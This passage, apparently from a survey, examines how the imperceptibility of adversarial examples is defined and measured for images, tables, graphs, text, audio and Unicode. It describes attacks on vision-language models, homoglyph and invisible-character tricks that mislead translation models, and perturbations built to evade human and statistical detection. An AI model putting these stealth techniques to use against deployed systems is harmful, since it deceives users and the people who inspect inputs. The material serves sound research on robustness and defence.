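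For simplicity, this example uses invented ratings and omits that model. Maya rates four real photographs 2, 2, 1 and −1, and four altered ones 2, 1, 1 and −1. Her averages are 1.0 and 0.75, so her gap is 0.25. Suppose 25 people each produce a gap this way, and the gaps average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.50. The standard error of the average is then 0.50/√25 = 0.10. The table uses Δ = 0.2 and also shows the results for 100 people with the same average and standard deviation.

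| Invented data | 25 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the average gap | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary test, assuming a gap of zero | p = 0.33 | p = 0.048 |
| Assuming a gap of 0.2 or more | p = 0.16 | p = 0.024 |
| Assuming a gap of −0.2 or less | p = 0.003 | p < 0.001 |
| Equivalent within 0.2? | Not shown | Yes |

With 25 people, the ordinary test finds no difference, but the true difference could still be 0.2 or more. With 100 people, the ordinary test detects a difference, and the equivalence test shows that it is smaller than 0.2. These two results are compatible because a real difference can still be within the tolerance.

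### How the tolerance was chosen

Fazlija and colleagues derived the tolerance of 0.2 from their first three experiments, which had 74, 61 and 61 participants. For each experiment, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants and calculated each group's mean rating of the real pictures. The experiment with 74 participants had the widest range of group means, from 0.748 to 1.114. The largest deviation from its overall mean of 0.921 was 0.193, which they rounded to a tolerance of 0.2 in either direction.

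A tolerance chosen this way reflects how much the average rating of real pictures varies between groups of raters. It doesn't show that a gap of 0.2 is too small to matter to someone deciding whether to trust a picture. The tolerance also depends on group size, since averages from larger groups would vary less and justify a stricter tolerance. The simulated groups overlapped heavily, so they probably understate how much the average from a fresh group of 50 would differ.

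### The ratings of six attacks

The study by Fazlija and colleagues includes ratings from 346 people recruited through Prolific. Each participant had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the altered picture in at least five of six practice pairs. They then rated 50 real photographs and 50 pictures altered by a single attack, in random order and without the originals alongside. Six further items checked that they were paying attention.

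Three of the attacks change colours. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, while cAdv and Natural Color Fool recolour particular regions. The other three use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. DiffAttack mostly alters edges in the background, AdvPP sharpens edges and deforms background details, and ACA produces a new picture that only vaguely resembles the original. The success rate in the table is the share of photographs on which the attack fooled the model.

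| Attack | Participants | Success rate | Mean rating, real | Mean rating, altered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 74 | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 61 | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 61 | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 50 | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 50 | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 50 | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

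All six attacks failed the equivalence test. Even the smallest gap, for AdvPP, is more than five times the tolerance. Fazlija and colleagues conclude from these failures that the gaps exceed 0.2. By their own argument, a failed test can't prove this, but the conclusion holds because the p-values round to 1.000. A test in the opposite direction, which starts by assuming a gap of 0.2 or less, would therefore have a p-value below 0.001.

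The real photographs came from the same collection in every experiment, but participants rated them about 0.3 to 0.4 lower on average alongside AdvPP's pictures than alongside those of the first four attacks in the table. When the altered pictures were harder to spot, people were also less sure that the real ones were real. An attack's mean rating can therefore be misleading on its own, and researchers need to compare it with the same participants' ratings of real pictures.

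The most successful attack was also the most visible and the least successful was the least visible, but six attacks are too few to establish a pattern. The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 trained to resist changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, which may have forced them to make larger changes than an ordinary model would require. The participants rated signs of modification but did not label the objects, so the study tests only the third condition of the definition. It is doubtful that ACA meets the first condition, because its images often show the main object in an abstract form.

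### GPT-4o and automatic metrics

A full study of one attack costs about £215, so Fazlija and colleagues tried cheaper substitutes. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images, much the same instructions as the human participants and had it rate each picture separately. They also computed eight automatic metrics and ranked the attacks on each, giving five points to the best attack and none to the worst, so the highest possible total was 40.

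| Attack | Gap, people | Gap, GPT-4o | Altered pictures that GPT-4o rated below zero | Points from automatic metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1.11 | 1.31 | 29% | 17 |
| ACA | 1.87 | 2.44 | 61% | 11 |
| SemanticAdv | 1.98 | 2.71 | 89% | 21 |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | 3.32 | 89% | 21 |
| cAdv | 2.59 | 3.22 | 90% | 19 |
| Natural Color Fool | 2.72 | 3.31 | 95% | 31 |

GPT-4o distinguished AdvPP's pictures from real photographs, giving them an average of +0.50 and the photographs 1.81, although the positive score alone would suggest that AdvPP's pictures fooled it. It rated 29% of AdvPP's pictures below zero and at most 4% of the real ones, which gives an advantage ζ of at least 0.25. Ranking the attacks by the gap between real and adversarial ratings gives nearly the same order for GPT-4o as for people, with only DiffAttack out of place. GPT-4o can therefore serve as a cheap first check,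 but people still need to rate any attack that it doesn't flag.

The automatic metrics did much worse. Natural Color Fool had the highest total, although people found its pictures the easiest to spot, while AdvPP and ACA had low totals. Most of these metrics compare neural-network features of whole sets of pictures, so they can fail to detect an unnatural colour that any viewer would notice. TOPIQ, which scores each altered picture against its original, was the most consistent of 15 further comparisons, but its correlation with human ratings rarely exceeded 0.3 and was close to zero for three of the attacks. These correlations were calculated across individual pictures, whereas the 0.94 for LPIPS was calculated across the averages for whole attacks.

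### How the question changes the answer

Smaller studies have reported much better results for attackers, partly because their questions differed. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) alters a square that covers 14% of a photograph. The method selects a textured area that also matters to the classifier, since people tolerate more change in busy textures. It then changes a pixel's red, green and blue values by the same amount to preserve the base colour, with no norm bound on the change.

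Twenty-eight people with a machine-learning background each saw 20 pairs of pictures, with one clean and one altered picture in each pair. They could mark the left picture, the right picture, both, or neither as adversarial. They identified the altered picture in 4.2% of the pairs from this method, compared with 94.5% when a standard attack changed each value in the same kind of square by up to 16/255.

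The 4.2% cannot be compared directly with a rate from a two-way choice, where people who see nothing are right half the time, because participants in this study could answer "both look clean" even if they had a faint suspicion. Seeing obvious squares in the other half of the pairs may also have led them to expect large changes. The result is still strong evidence that the patches are hard to see, because participants had an unaltered copy to compare with.

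In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked people to identify pictures altered by M-Attack-V2, a norm-bounded attack that makes models that describe images respond as if they had received a different picture. Participants saw 25 altered and 25 clean pictures in random order, without the original alongside, and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean".

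| L∞ budget (0-to-255 scale) | Altered pictures identified | Clean pictures recognised | Advantage ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 42% | 98% | 0.40 |
| 8 | 27.4% | 93.1% | 0.205 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that 58% of the altered pictures passed as clean at the larger budget. But participants hardly ever flagged clean pictures, so about 95% of the pictures they flagged were altered. If "perturbed" counted as −1 and "clean" as +1, the gap between the average ratings of clean and altered pictures would be 0.80 at the larger budget and about 0.41 at the smaller one, both well above a tolerance of 0.2. The smaller budget made the attack harder to see but lowered its success rate from 100% to 98% on Grok 4.7 and from 94% to 69% on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

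In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 perturbed pictures, ten from each of four attacks, but told them that exactly half were perturbed and asked them to select the 20 most perturbed. Participants selected 84% of the pictures from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 30% from the original M-Attack and 32% from M-Attack-V2. Because they had to select exactly 20, the four percentages must average 50%, and even someone who could see every change would have had to leave out half the pictures. The percentages rank the attacks by visibility but can't show that any of them is imperceptible. Adding a cruder attack to the set would lower the figures for the others.

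At the same nominal budget of 16/255, the detection rate was 94.5% in Dutta and Zhang's study and 42% in Zhao and colleagues'. Whether participants could see the original image probably explains some of this difference. The square may also matter, since people in Sen and colleagues' study noticed a changed central square sooner than a change to the whole picture.

Viewing time also varies between studies. Participants in the study by Fazlija and colleagues set their own pace and averaged 6.8 seconds per picture, whereas the earlier LPIPS study showed each picture for one second. Neither Dutta and Zhang nor Zhao and colleagues report how long people looked. In the study by Fazlija and colleagues, people took over eight seconds per picture in the AdvPP and ACA experiments and about six in the others. Faster participants tended to be more accurate, but this may be because people who easily see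 a change can answer quickly, not because less time helps. To measure the effect of time, researchers would have to assign viewing times at random.

DiffAttack can badly distort written text, and whether raters notice depends on all these choices. Suppose it garbles a shop sign behind a parked car. A rater asked to name the main object says "car", and one who sees the picture for half a second may never read the sign. Given ten seconds and a request to look for tampering, the same rater may well find the distortion. A rater who can compare the picture with the original can find it without being able to read the language.

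### Equal averages can hide obvious fakes

An attack can satisfy Δ-imperceptibility even if some of its pictures are obviously fake. Suppose that real photographs have an average rating of 1.0, and so do 95 of an attacker's 100 pictures, but everyone rates the other five −2. The attacker's average is 0.85, so the gap is 0.15, within the tolerance of 0.2. With these ratings, up to one picture in 15 could be an obvious fake. An attacker who needs only one picture to get through might accept that, but one who uploads 50 from the same account would probably be detected.

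Altered pictures that look unusually real can also offset obvious fakes in the average rating. Suppose everyone rates every real photograph +1, three-quarters of the altered pictures +2 and the rest −2. Both averages are 1.0, so the gap is zero, but the ratings separate the two groups perfectly, with an advantage of 1. Fazlija and colleagues recommend reporting more detailed statistics than the means, and have published the ratings of each picture. A stricter definition could limit the share of altered pictures that most raters call modified, or compare the full distributions of ratings.

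### Untrained raters and expert inspectors

Most of the evidence against the six attacks comes from people who had a few minutes of instruction and used screens that the researchers could not control. A trained inspector can presumably notice any change that these people notice, and one who knows how to examine compression traces may also find changes they miss. Dutta and Zhang's participants knew about machine learning, and most were familiar with adversarial examples, but that is different from training in image forensics. A claim of Δ-imperceptibility therefore applies only to people like the raters, working under similar conditions.

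Conversely, a failed test doesn't show that people would notice the change in everyday life. Participants signed up for a study called "How good are you at detecting modified images?", read a list of typical signs of editing, and rated a set in which half the pictures were altered. A moderator checking uploads sees far fewer altered pictures, so most of their flags could be false alarms.

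## Text, tables, graphs and sound

People can rate a photograph by looking at it, but they can learn little by looking at a bank's customer records or a social network with thousands of members. In text, almost any edit is visible. For these inputs, researchers have had to decide who inspects the input and what that person or program checks.

### Tables: weighting changes by an expert's attention

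One pixel is much like another, but the columns of a table aren't interchangeable. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, Vincent Ballet and colleagues consider a bank customer who puts false information in a loan application. The customer wants a model to approve the loan and wants the form to look credible to any employee who reads it. Ballet and colleagues assume that the employee checks some columns, such as income, more carefully than others. They define the perceptibility of a change as

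d_v(r) = ‖r ⊙ v‖p²

Here r is the list of changes, v is a list of positive weights for how likely the expert is to investigate each column, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The attacker looks for the r that minimizes d_v(r) while changing the model's decision and keeping the record coherent (no negative ages, for example).

Suppose the bank scales every column from 0 to 1, and the weights are 0.8 for income, 0.6 for age and 0.1 for number of pets. Priya could overstate her income by 0.1, or claim four pets instead of none, a change of 0.4 on a scale that ends at ten pets. With the L2 norm, d_v is (0.1 × 0.8)² = 0.0064 for income and (0.4 × 0.1)² = 0.0016 for pets. The lie about pets is four times as large but counts as less perceptible. It helps her only if the model gives pets more weight than the expert does.

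On four sets of financial records, this attack changed the model's decision 86% to 97% of the time. DeepFool, an attack that keeps the ordinary L2 norm small, succeeded nearly every time. On records of credit-card defaults, this attack's average perturbation was larger than DeepFool's in the ordinary norm (0.061 against 0.023) but smaller in the weighted norm (0.002 against 0.005).

The definition ranks changes but sets no threshold below which an expert would miss them. Ballet and colleagues compare the changes with the weighted distance from each record to the nearest other real record. The average change was about 6% of that distance for the credit-card defaults but nearly four times that distance for a set of Australian credit applications.

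No experts took part in the study. The weights come from each column's correlation with the correct decision, as a proxy for what an expert would check. The experiments enforced coherence only by keeping each column between its lowest and highest recorded values, which still allows impossible combinations, such as an applicant aged 20 with 25 years of work experience. They also treated whole numbers as continuous, so an altered record could contain 3.7 pets.

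### Graphs: passing a test on the number of connections

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as people joined by friendships or papers joined by citations. A model may have to classify each node, for instance by a paper's topic. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) limit the number of changes to the graph, but argue that this limit may not be enough and that nobody can inspect a large graph by eye. They therefore also require the altered graph to keep certain statistics of the original.

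The main one is the degree distribution. A node's degree is its number of edges, and in many real networks the share of nodes with degree d is roughly proportional to d^(−α), a pattern called a power law. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a minimum degree, d_min, and collect the degrees of all nodes that reach it, separately for the original graph and the altered one.
2. Estimate α for the original degrees, the altered degrees and both sets combined, with α ≈ 1 + m / Σ ln(d_i / (d_min − ½)), where m is the number of degrees in the set.
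3. Compute the log-likelihood l of each set, which measures how well its power law fits.
4. Accept the altered graph only if Λ = 2·[l(original) + l(altered) − l(combined)] is below 0.004.

Λ is zero when the two graphs have the same degrees, and it grows as two separate power laws fit better than a single shared one. (The formula for l printed in the paper adds a term that a power law requires subtracting. The figures below use the standard form.)

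Statisticians would normally reject the hypothesis that two graphs share a distribution only when Λ exceeds 3.84, which happens by chance in 5% of cases. That threshold would pass any graph that the test couldn't prove different, the same weakness that led Fazlija and colleagues to use equivalence tests for human ratings. Zügner and colleagues therefore make the test so strict that it would reject 95% of pairs of graphs drawn from the same power law.

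The 95% figure makes the test sound stricter than it is, because an altered graph starts as a copy of the original, with Λ at zero, rather than as a fresh sample. The threshold therefore works as a second budget that limits how far α can move. One citation network in the experiments has 2,810 nodes. In a graph of that size, with α near 2.5 and every node counted, α can move by about 0.0025, compared with about 0.08 under the usual threshold.

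Some large changes leave Λ at exactly zero. Suppose six people form two separate triangles of friends, A–B–C and D–E–F. An attacker deletes the friendships A–B and D–E and adds A–D and B–E. Everyone still has two friends, but the triangles have become a single ring in which no one's two friends know each other. Repeated swaps like this could rewire a whole network without changing any degree, so only the budget on the number of changes would stop them.

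*Structack* (2021) proposes a stricter definition that would catch this. It also compares the two graphs' local clustering coefficients. A node's coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are connected to each other. In the example, every coefficient falls from 1 to 0. An attack counts as unnoticeable only if both the degrees and the coefficients appear to come from the same distributions as before the attack.

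The swap can also change the correct answer. If the task is to identify A's circle of friends, the answer is clear in the original graph, but the ring can be split into two groups of three neighbours in three equally good ways, and only one of them puts A and B together. A false citation, by contrast, doesn't change a paper's topic, which depends on its content. Neither statistical test checks whether the true class has changed, so a definition based on these tests assumes, as the norm bound does, that the original label still applies.

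Nodes often have features too, such as the words that appear in a paper. Zügner and colleagues allow an attacker to delete any feature, but to add feature i to node u only if

p(i | S_u) = (1/|S_u|) · Σ_{j∈S_u} E_ij / d_j > σ

S_u is the set of features the node already has. E_ij is 1 if features i and j occur together anywhere in the original graph and 0 otherwise, and d_j is the number of features that occur together with j. The threshold σ is half the highest value p could reach for that node.

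Suppose a paper's two recorded words are "protein", which occurs with 4 other words in the collection, and "method", which occurs with 100. The highest possible p is ½·(1/4 + 1/100) = 0.13, so σ is 0.065. The attacker may add "enzyme" if it has occurred with "protein" but not with "method", since p is then 0.125. A word that has occurred with "method" but not with "protein" has a p of 0.005, which is below σ, so it would stand out.

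Later papers have kept parts of this approach. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019) reuses the degree test together with a budget. How to measure unnoticeability on graphs is still an open question, and *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) proposes a new measure.

### Text: meaning, grammar and suspicion

A reader who has two different sentences can always find some difference between them. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines a successful adversarial example as an altered text that fools the model and satisfies a set of yes-or-no constraints, which depend on the attacker's situation. The paper illustrates four constraints by changing Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" in ways that violate them.

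| Constraint | Altered line that violates it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" | It means something else |
| Grammar | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" | The verb form is wrong |
| Overlap | The same line with many letters replaced by digits and symbols | Too many characters differ |
| Non-suspicion | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" | Shakespeare never used "gonna" |

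Only overlap resembles a norm, since a program can count the characters that differ. To test meaning, Morris and colleagues ask people to rate whether the changes preserve the original's meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and require an average of at least 4. They warn against asking how similar two texts are, because people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. To test non-suspicion, they show judges an unlabeled mix of original and altered texts, and the share of judges who call an altered text "computer-altered" must not exceed a limit.

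That limit applies only to altered texts, so it doesn't account for false alarms. In the experiment, each film-review sentence received ten answers. Judges called altered sentences "computer-altered" 570 times out of 1,000, but they also gave that answer for originals 186 times out of 1,000. With a limit of 10%, even the average original would fail. Subtracting the second rate from the first accounts for these false alarms and gives an advantage of 0.38.

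Morris and colleagues tested two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that replace words with supposed synonyms. TextFooler, for example, changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". The average rating for preserved meaning was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both well short of 4. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

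The researchers then tightened TextFooler's limits on word and sentence similarity until people agreed, on average, that the meaning survived, and added the grammar checker. These are the results on the film reviews:

| | Original limits | Tightened limits |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating for preserved meaning | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Altered texts with new grammatical errors | 28.3% | 0% |
| Judges' accuracy at spotting altered texts | 69.2% | 58.8% |
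| Attack success rate | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Most of the attack's reported success therefore depended on changes that broke its own constraints. Under the tightened limits, the judges still had an advantage of about 0.18, assuming they again saw equal numbers of original and altered texts.

A change can also satisfy the constraints and still alter the true class. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Whether a text looks suspicious also depends on the setting. A sentence that looks normal in a young child's homework may look odd in an academic paper.

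### Sound: staying below the masking threshold

A recording is a list of numbers, so an attacker can bound the change with an Lp norm, but listeners can often hear changes that are small by that measure. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) instead uses masking, the effect in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. The masking threshold is the level at each frequency below which a listener can't hear an added sound.

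To calculate the threshold, a program cuts the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, about an eighth of a second each, and measures the power at each frequency. It picks out the peaks loud enough to mask other sounds, estimates how far the masking from each one spreads, and combines these estimates with the quietest level that people can hear in silence. If θ_x(k) is the resulting threshold for recording x at frequency k, a change δ is inaudible under this definition when, in every window,

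p̄_δ(k) ≤ θ_x(k) for every k

Here p̄_δ(k) is the power of the change in decibels, on a scale that puts the loudest component of the original at 96.

Suppose the masking thresholds at three frequencies are 60, 40 and 20 decibels, and the change measures 50, 45 and 10 decibels. The loudest part of the change is masked, but the part at 45 decibels exceeds its threshold by 5. Qin and colleagues' attack penalises the average excess over all frequencies, which is 5/3 here. Because this is a penalty rather than a strict limit, the change in the finished recording may still exceed the threshold in places.

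The researchers used this method to make a speech-recognition system transcribe all 1,000 recordings as sentences of their choice. They recruited 80 people to listen to some of the results through headphones, excluded 3 who failed simple checks, and compared the masked attack with an earlier one that limits only the largest change to any sample.

| What listeners did | Unaltered recordings | Masked attack | Earlier attack | Advantage against masked attack |
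|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single recording | 19% | 23% | 66% | 0.04 |
| Picked the original from a pair | 50% expected by chance | 66% | 82% | 0.32 |
| Called a pair identical | 85% | 76% | 24% | 0.09 |

The advantage in the middle row is the 66% of choices that were correct minus the 34% that were incorrect. The masked attack therefore arouses little suspicion in someone who hears one recording, but it fails a side-by-side comparison. Qin and colleagues found no significant difference between 23% and 19%, although that alone doesn't prove the rates are equal. Listeners became about 3% better at telling the recordings apart in the second half of the session.

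Masking was much less effective when the attack also had to work despite the echoes of a simulated room. Listeners heard noise in 83% of those recordings and 6% of unaltered ones, an advantage of 0.77. The researchers think the rate for unaltered recordings fell from 19% because the altered ones were so obvious. People's ratings of real photographs similarly depended on the altered pictures shown with them. Masking relies on a limit of human hearing that doesn't apply to a program reading the samples directly.

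### Character encodings: an exact case

A computer stores text as numbers and draws a shape on the screen for each one. The Latin letter x and the Cyrillic letter х have different numbers but usually look the same. Some characters have no visible shape at all. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, call a change to a text's encoding imperceptible if it meets either of two conditions:

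- a renderer that follows the standards (the software that draws text) produces exactly the same picture as before, or
- the picture changes so slightly that an average reader, using common fonts, would not notice.

For the weaker condition, they suggest that a computer-vision model or the largest difference between pixels could replace the human reader. The pixel measure is the L∞ norm again, applied to an image of the text instead of the text itself.

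No measurement is needed if the picture is exactly the same. Let R(s) be the picture that a renderer draws from a string s, and let s′ be an altered string with R(s′) = R(s). Anyone who sees only the screen must give the same verdict on s′ as on s. The advantage is therefore exactly zero for every such observer over any number of messages, even if the observer has the original alongside. This holds for each input separately, whereas Definition 4 applies only to the attack as a whole.

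Unicode, the standard list of characters, had 143,859 entries in 2021, which allows about 4 × 10^51 strings of ten characters. The observer sees only pictures of these strings, so an attacker who starts from benign messages and keeps every picture the same still matches the distribution of pictures.

The success bound doesn't limit the attack either, because the reader never sees the character codes that the model takes as input. In 2021, Boucher and colleagues found that Google Translate correctly translated "paypal" into Russian, but returned the Russian word for "father" when they replaced one Latin letter with its Cyrillic lookalike.

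A program that reads the stored numbers is a different distinguisher. If benign users never put a Cyrillic letter inside a Latin word and the attacker always does, the program has an advantage of 1 after one message. The success bound applies to this program, so the attacker's stored strings must differ statistically from benign ones whenever the attack raises the model's error rate.

The zero advantage means only that a reader can't tell an altered message from the same message unaltered. The reader can still read the message, so if the attacker sends only advertisements, the reader will recognise them as advertisements.

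The result also depends on the software that displays the text. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports a test of 235 Unicode characters that seemed likely to be invisible. The researchers displayed each one in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet-style file, and kept the 130 that had no visible effect in any of them. They stress that "invisibility may be context-dependent", since some browsers or editors may show a symbol or a gap. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that messages with invisible or look-alike characters arrived intact and looked the same on Android and iOS phones. A claim of perfect indistinguishability therefore has to specify the software as well as the reader.

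What a reader can observe also depends on their software. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, points out that anyone can see the hidden characters by copying the text into a Unicode inspector, a tool that lists every stored character. Some PDF viewers remove the hidden characters before displaying the page, so they are also missing from text copied from such a viewer.

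## Norm bounds compared with the alternatives

A hidden character is invisible to a reader but obvious to a program, so whether it counts as imperceptible depends on the definition. The same goes for most attacks on photographs. The table below applies each definition to five inputs:

- *Noise:* a photograph in which an attack has moved the pixel values by up to 8/255.
- *Shift:* a photograph moved sideways by one pixel, with real scenery in the new column at the edge.
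- *Recoloured wall:* a photograph in which an attacker has changed the colour of a background wall.
- *Misread photograph:* an unaltered photograph that the attacker picked because the model gets it wrong.
- *Hidden character:* a text message with one invisible character added.

"Yes" means the input counts as imperceptible. Definitions that use a detector's advantage apply to a population of inputs, so in those rows the attacker sends many inputs of the same kind.

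| Definition | Noise | Shift | Recoloured wall | Misread photograph | Hidden character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bound (L∞ up to 8/255) | Yes: within the limit | No: values jump at sharp edges | No: the wall's values change too much | Yes: distance is zero | No verdict: text has no pixel values |
| Perceptual distance (LPIPS) | Depends on the budget | Depends on the budget | Depends on the budget | Yes: distance is zero | No verdict: it compares pictures |
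| Zero advantage, people at a screen | No: ζ was about 0.2 in one test | Yes, as far as people can see | No, for the attacks tested so far | Nearly: such photographs may look more cluttered | Yes: the screen looks the same |
| Zero advantage, programs reading the file | No: batch tests catch it | Probably not: compression leaves traces | No: GPT-4o spots most of them | No: the mix of photographs changes | No: the extra code is in the file |
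| Asymptotic stealth | No verdict: one input size shows no rate | No verdict: same reason | No verdict: same reason | No verdict: same reason | No verdict: same reason |
| Capped evidence over many observations, people at a screen | No: the evidence adds up | Yes, if each picture gives none | No: the evidence adds up | No: a slight excess of hard pictures shows in time | Yes, for any number of messages |
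| Δ-imperceptibility (Δ = 0.2) | Probably not: the gap was about 0.41 for a similar attack | Probably yes: raters don't see the original | No: gaps exceeded 2.5 | No verdict: the model must get the original right | No verdict: it covers pictures only |

The norm bound accepts the noise and rejects the shift, while human raters would probably do the opposite. A program might still detect the shift if the photograph was JPEG-compressed first, because JPEG works on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and the shift moves the block pattern out of place.

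The judgements about the recoloured wall are based on attacks that recolour whole regions, often in unnatural colours. Changing a white wall to cream might be much harder to notice, because a viewer without the original has no reason to expect white.

In what Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack", the attacker submits an ordinary test picture that the model misclassifies. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to it, because every model made some of these errors. Many defences against small perturbations increase these errors and so make the attack easier.

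### Certification by randomised smoothing

A major advantage of norm bounds is that they turn robustness into a mathematical statement that a computer can sometimes prove. They do this by giving every picture within the budget the same label as the original photograph, which Gilmer and colleagues call label propagation, although that label can be wrong.

Randomised smoothing is a widely used method of proof. Starting from any classifier f, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the picture, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label. Let p be the probability that f gives this label to a noisy copy. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if p exceeds ½, the smoothed classifier returns the same label for every picture within an L2 distance of

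R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius R is about 1.16. No attack within that distance can change the label, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the program runs f on N noisy copies and calculates a lower bound on p that has at most a small, chosen probability of being wrong. If that probability is 0.001 and all the copies get the same label, the largest radius the program can certify is 1.83σ with 200 copies and 3.81σ with 100,000. On a 224 × 224 colour photograph, a change of up to 8/255 per value can have an L2 norm of 12.2. To certify that distance with 100,000 copies, σ would have to be at least 3.2, which is more than three times the whole range from black to white.

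### An L2 bound as a bound on advantage

The proof also connects norm bounds with indistinguishability. Suppose an observer knows both the original picture and the altered one, and must tell which of them is being shown through Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the pictures are an L2 distance α apart, the observer's best possible advantage is exactly 2Φ(α/2σ) − 1, by the formula for a Gaussian shift. For a given σ, this advantage depends only on the L2 distance, so for this observer an L2 budget is equivalent to a cap on ζ. With σ = 0.5, a cap of 0.05 corresponds to an L2 budget of about 0.063.

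The formula also covers an observer who has k independent noisy views of the same picture. The observer can average out some of the noise, so α√k replaces α. At the budget of 0.063, increasing the number of views from 1 to 100 raises the advantage from 0.05 to 0.47.

In a smoothed classifier, f is an observer of this kind because it receives only noisy copies of the picture. Altering the picture can't lower p by more than the best observer's advantage, because otherwise f would be a better detector than the best observer. For p = 0.99, this argument guarantees that the label stays the same up to a distance of 1.32σ. A sharper calculation shows that p can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − α/σ), which gives the full radius of 2.33σ.

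The L2 norm would measure visibility exactly for a hypothetical observer who sees each pixel with independent noise, because all patterns with the same L2 norm would be equally hard for that observer to see. For human viewers, however, Sen and colleagues found that the L2 norm at which a change was first noticed varied by a factor of at least 90 between patterns.

Franzmeyer and colleagues use both kinds of limit to match defences to attacks. Smoothing can defend against attacks with a small L2 budget, and a detector can defend against attacks with a large KL divergence if the victim can respond safely to an alarm. Their illusory attacks get past both defences by making large changes that leave little statistical evidence.

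### Current results of smoothing

The main weakness of smoothing is the choice of σ. A low σ limits the radius, while a high σ hides so much of the picture that f makes more mistakes. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose σ separately for each picture. One smoothed model selects σ, and a second uses it to classify the picture. The proof requires σ to stay the same throughout the certified region, so the final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii. The two models' chances of a false certificate add up.

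Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a proven radius of at least a given size. Sun and colleagues report that their method improves certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 over earlier methods of this type, with relative gains of 15.6% at a radius of 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0. A relative gain of 20% would raise a certified accuracy of 40% to 48%. The method takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing at inference.

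The amount of computation remains a problem. *LipNeXt* (2026) estimates that certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs, and argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses. It favours deterministic certificates, which rely on a strict limit on how fast the network's output can change as the input changes. *RRISE* (2026) instead trains a second network to estimate the radius in a single run, and reports certified accuracy close to that of the full procedure. However, the estimated radius is proven only if the second network's errors are also bounded.

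A certificate gives a lower bound on robustness, and models often withstand more attacks than it guarantees. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certified and measured robustness for a model that detects network intrusions. Certified accuracy ranged from 59.4% to 81.7%, while the model withstood between 91.4% and 100% of attacks. Part of the gap arises because the attack figures exclude inputs the model already got wrong. The attacks were also designed against a different model, so attacks designed against this one might have succeeded more often.

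### Training and benchmarks with a fixed budget

A fixed budget also gives developers something to train against. According to Tramèr, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% accuracy under attack on the training images, but accuracy on new images is much lower. He takes this as a sign that extra data would help more than extra computing power.

Robustness to perturbations bounded in one norm may not extend to other changes. Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which performs well against attacks within its L∞ budget. When they changed only background pixels, by any amount, the digit stayed readable but accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a single line across the digit at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of only six tries.

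Given a stated budget and attack, a developer can calculate whether a defence's benefit justifies the loss in ordinary accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues cite a comparison by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow in which one defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The comparison used a ten-step attack, and a stronger attack would raise that figure.

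Shared benchmarks depend on the same convention. RobustBench, which Francesco Croce and colleagues introduced in 2020, ranks published models under common norm budgets with a standard set of attacks. For CIFAR-10 without extra training data, Tramèr took a leading classifier of the time and measured these accuracies under L∞ attack:

| L∞ budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 2/255 | 85% |
| 4/255 | 79% |
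| 10/255 | 59% |
| 13/255 | 44% |

These figures date from 2022, and newer models have probably overtaken them. A comparable ranking based on human ratings would be slow to maintain, because every new attack needs new raters.

### Tramèr's reduction

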